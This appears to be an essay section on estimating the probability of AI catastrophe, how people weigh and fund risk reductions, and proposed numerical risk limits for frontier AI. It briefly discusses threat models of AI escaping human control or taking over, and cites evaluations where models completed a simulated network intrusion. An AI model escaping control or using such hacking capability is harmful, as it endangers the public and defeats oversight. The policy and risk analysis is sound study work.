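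The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the human population, the sceptics' estimate rose to 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. So a large part of the dispute was about when AI would become dangerous. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the rest seemed to come from broader beliefs, such as how fragile the world is and how well regulators respond to threats. The more hopeful forecasters in the 2026 survey gave a similar reason, saying they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

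These estimates are all far above one in a million, and few specialists publish estimates that low. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. When asked for a figure in 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 1 in 5 million.

One way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to break it into steps. Suppose six things must happen, such as someone building a sufficiently powerful system, the system having harmful aims, and people failing to stop it. If each step has a 10% chance given the ones before, the total is one in a million. If each has a 60% chance, the total is nearly 5%. Two people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of almost 50,000 even though neither thinks any step is absurd or inevitable. The estimate will be too low if there are other routes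 to the same disaster, and too high if the list leaves out a step that might well fail.

It is hard to keep an estimate of one in a million if you admit you could be wrong about the steps. Suppose you are 99% sure that the chance is one in a million, but think there is a 1% chance that the people who say 5% are right. Your overall probability is then about 1 in 2,000, which is above the 1 in 10,000 below which Buffon thought a risk could be ignored. To keep it near one in a million, you would have to give them no more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right.

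A sceptic can object that this reasoning would let anyone raise your probability of anything by naming a large number, like the stranger who promises a fortune for your wallet. The objection works against a stranger with no evidence, but it is weaker against AI researchers who describe a mechanism and have worked on the systems. The public survey partly supports the objection, because it shows that a person can write 2% without holding a belief that definite. If the same is true of researchers, their 5% deserves less weight as a measurement, but giving it less weight is still far from being 49,999-to-1 confident that they are wrong.

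## Choosing among measures that reduce AI risk

People who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe still have to choose how to lower it. Suppose there is an 11% chance that AI escapes human control and ends civilisation, and a separate 1% chance that civilisation ends in a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI's help. A government can afford only one of two measures. Better controls on AI would cut the first risk from 11% to 10%, while screening orders for synthetic DNA would eliminate the second.

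Each measure removes one percentage point of risk. The last column below shows how large each reduction might feel, based on Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses.

| | Loss of control | Pandemic | Chance of surviving both | Fall in decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 11% | 1% | 88.11% | |
| Better controls | 10% | 1% | 89.10% | 0.010 |
| DNA screening | 11% | 0 | 89.00% | 0.040 |

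By these weights, screening feels about four times as valuable as better controls, but better controls are slightly more likely to save civilisation. This is because civilisation would still have an 11% chance of losing control of AI if screening saved it from the pandemic, but only a 1% chance of dying in the pandemic if better controls kept it from losing control of AI.

Choosing screening here lowers the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the same weights could lead to a much worse choice. If better controls cut the risk from 11% to 8%, the chance of survival would be 91.08%, yet screening would still feel more valuable. The controls would have to cut the risk to about 7.3% to feel as valuable as removing the 1% risk.

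This comparison applies laboratory weights to a new case and is not an experimental result. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights from 25 students' choices about modest sums. The shoppers who paid a large premium to remove the last of a household risk showed a similar preference, but the risk they faced was injury rather than the end of civilisation.

### Dividing $100 million among three disasters

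Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people divide money among several threats to human survival. With most risks, a second loss still matters after the first, so the harms add up. With existential risks, once one catastrophe has happened it matters much less whether the others do. The aim is therefore to maximise the chance of surviving all of them, which for independent risks is a product:

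(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

Here, s is the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, v is the amount spent, and a is how much each unit of spending adds to that chance. Elga and colleagues assume that every dollar spent on a given risk helps equally, and that even the whole budget could not eliminate any single risk.

They prove that the best allocation depends on the ratio s/a, which they call complacency. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the next lowest, both risks should receive money, and so on until the budget runs out. If k risks receive money from a budget T, each gets

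T/k + (the average starting ratio of the k risks − its own starting ratio).

In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Spending the whole budget on one of them would raise the first chance to 9% or the second to 80%. Dividing each current chance by the increase the whole budget would bring gives 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1, so the deadlier catastrophe should get 60% of the money.

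| Share spent on the deadlier catastrophe | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20% |
| 50% | 3.90% |
| 60% | 3.92% |
| 100% | 3.60% |

Someone who had to spend all the money on one of the two catastrophes should choose the deadlier one, even though the money would lower the risk of that catastrophe by five percentage points and the risk of the other by 40.

Across all the experiments, 2,072 American adults recruited online completed the task and passed an attention check. Each played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million between reducing the risks of three unnamed disasters. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability, and they wrote down their reasons. There were 120 such problems, and each person did six.

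The 783 participants in the first experiment spread the money too evenly. On a scale of evenness from 0 (everything on one disaster) to 1.10 (equal shares), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and theirs averaged 1.03. The gap may be smaller for individuals, because Elga and colleagues seem to have calculated evenness from the average allocation for each problem. If half the participants put everything on one disaster and half put everything on another, the average would be an even split between the two.

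People also gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to measure how strongly people responded to each piece of information. People's response to how much good the money would do was 2.39, compared with 2.98 for the best allocations. Their response to the chance of survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63. Carelessness would weaken both responses, so it doesn't easily explain why the response to the chance of survival fell so much further short.

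A second experiment tested whether different wording would help. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another 492 also saw how many times spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply the chance of avoiding it. This should have made the task much easier, since the money should always go first to preventing the disaster with the largest multiplier.

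Neither version helped, and both may have made the choices worse. The response to the chance of survival fell to 0.34 in one group and 0.40 in the other. The correlation between people's average allocations and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both. Elga and colleagues report that wording made no significant difference. One of their tests could not have detected a difference, because it compared the average share, which is always a third with three disasters, but a more suitable test also found none. The multipliers seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the other participants.

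Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk. They didn't test this, but it should also help with the certainty effect. In the example of AI controls and DNA screening, the labels would show reductions of 0.99 and 0.89 percentage points, leaving overall risks of 10.90% and 11.00%. The distortion arises only when people judge each risk separately, because a weighting function always gives a larger probability more weight and so can't make an overall risk of 11.00% look better than one of 10.90%.

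The stated probabilities ran from 1% to 99%, so humanity was very unlikely to survive in many of the imaginary worlds. In one of the paper's examples, it had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all three disasters. When a reader pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. He explained that, with two risks, raising the lower survival chance by a small amount does more good than raising the higher one by the same amount, and that the advantage equals the higher chance divided by the lower, minus 1. This advantage is 11% for survival chances of 89% and 99%, but less than 1% for 99% and 99.9%.

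For risks that small, people can add up the percentage points each measure removes. Overvaluing the removal of a small risk by a factor of four would be a much bigger mistake than adding instead of multiplying.

The experiment can't show whether people make that mistake, because its designers excluded every problem in which the budget could eliminate a disaster. They never mention the certainty effect. Participants neglected the most likely disasters, as the laboratory weights might lead one to expect, but a habit of dividing things evenly would explain this just as well.

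### What a percentage point is worth

To compare either measure with other uses of money, a government needs a price for reducing the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to assess safety rules. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

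At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. The same method values the two measures in the example by how much they raise everyone's chance of survival, with no premium for removing a risk completely. Better controls raise it by 0.99 percentage points, worth $99,000 per person, and DNA screening raises it by 0.89 points, worth $89,000.

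How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would achieve. Jones multiplies three numbers to get a rough minimum:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP a year.

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 1% is the risk itself, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In his full model, which counts only people alive now, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The best policy costs 15.8% of GDP a year and still leaves a risk of 0.67%.

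The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. It rises to 23.2% of GDP if the risk is 2%, falls to 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and is zero for any risk below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar would then buy too little safety. When Jones varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations, the average was 8.1% of GDP, but about a third gave zero. American college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another. If these are taken as risks over a decade, the justified spending would be almost a quarter of GDP at the first estimate and zero at the second.

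Jones doesn't discuss the certainty effect, and his method treats every percentage point of risk alike. But the $10 million he uses as the value of a life may be too high. Estimates based on what people pay for safety will overstate that value if people overweight small risks. Jones allows for values as low as $5 million, which would reduce optimal spending in his main case to 8.3% of GDP.

Economists have also asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. In slides that summarise his related work, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, the limit drops to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. Growiec and Prettner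 (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume growth of 30% a year and get a limit of 0.28%. Most of this disagreement is about how much people value being richer, and studying AI can't settle that question.

Growiec and Prettner conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. They assume that the risk recurs every year. At 2% a year, humanity can expect to last 50 years, and cutting the risk to 1.9% adds less than three. At 0.2% a year, it can expect to last 500 years, and cutting the risk to 0.1% adds another 500. The same reduction adds more years when the risk is closer to zero, so a preference for eliminating a recurring risk need not be a mistake. But this applies only to the total risk. Eliminating a small risk while a much larger one remains adds few years, and no more than reducing the larger one by the same amount.

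### Limits on acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries often set a limit on risk instead of putting a price on each reduction. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

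Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed something similar for the most advanced AI systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A dangerous capability is only a rough guide to risk, because it may cause little harm if few people can misuse it or if society has good defences.

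A risk threshold would apply one standard to very different dangers. It would also commit a company in advance, so that the company couldn't see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to inform decisions but not determine them.

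AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that each leading company should keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. It supposes that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its limit is enormously high compared with the one in a billion for aircraft. Expressing the limit per month also makes the risk look smaller than it is. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together run a 42% risk over 18 months, and 60% if development took a year longer.

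*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasting models read-only access to every leading lab's code and research notes. Their forecasts, such as the probability of a biological disaster within three months of a model's release, could then trigger regulation. Estimates would be more frequent, but their accuracy would be as hard to check as it is now.

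### Small changes on either side of a limit

A strict limit treats equal reductions in risk very differently. Suppose a regulator forbids any project with an estimated risk above 1%:

| Change in estimated risk | Reduction | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| From 11% to 10% | 1 percentage point | None, the project is still forbidden |
| From 1.1% to 0.9% | 0.2 points | The project may go ahead |
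| From 0.9% to zero | 0.9 points | None, the project was already allowed |

People who show the certainty effect place extra value on reducing a risk to zero. Someone who applies a strict limit, such as 1%, instead places extra value on getting below the limit and none on reducing the risk further, even to zero. The difference between 1.1% and 0.9% is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk, so the decision might depend on who made the estimate.

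Many industries soften this by using two limits, as the British nuclear rules do. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so small improvements count throughout that range. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that crossing a limit could trigger a milder response, such as notifying the board or running more tests.

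The effect of a limit also depends on how regulators group the risks. American rules for rocket launches used to limit each of three dangers, including explosive debris and toxic gas, to 30 in a million. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A launch with risks of 40, 10 and 10 in a million would break the old rule but pass the new one. A combined limit lets engineers reduce whichever danger is cheapest to reduce, and eliminating a small danger counts no more than reducing a larger one by the same amount.

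*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a monthly risk ceiling would affect an AI company. When the ceiling applies, the company slows development just enough to stay at it and moves the freed computing power into safety research. If that research is more productive than expected, the company can speed up again, so some of the benefit is faster development instead of lower risk.

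Gan's scenario also includes a deadline to keep a rival country from catching up. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the company's computing power. The company can meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If the research was somewhat more productive than that minimum, a company that did it first could reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. Many of these numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

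In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a limit at zero, but for a capability rather than a risk. Their lowest threshold for hacking uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. A model would need extra safeguards once it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. In the evaluations they cite, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never succeeded. They argue that a line between never and sometimes will be harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%.

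Whether a model crosses that line depends on how many attempts the testers allow. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts. To avoid relying on one lucky success, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement.

Some companies compare a new model's risk with that of existing models rather than with a fixed limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that the total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to add up to half a percentage point to the previous model's risk, ten models could add five points, although no single increase looked serious.

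### Whether anyone uses a numerical limit

None of the reviews published in 2026 names a developer or regulator that compares the estimated probability of a catastrophe with a fixed limit to decide whether to allow an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

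The wording that Anterola and colleagues collected shows that companies are far from setting a numerical limit. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no amount. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws without human help. Anthropic postponed setting a threshold for hacking, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends stating risk tolerance as a specific probability of a specific number of deaths or amount of damage, and gives one developer a score of zero for stating no tolerance.

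California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but Anterola and colleagues mention no maximum probability in either law. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. But according to Anterola and colleagues, the law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so a company with a lax threshold can comply more easily than one with a strict threshold.

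Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds on grounds of consistency and accountability. They don't appeal to the certainty effect, and the AI Futures Project doesn't mention it. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials would pay too much to reduce a small AI risk to zero. Officials would also need to decide how much risk to accept, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has yet publicly decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI.
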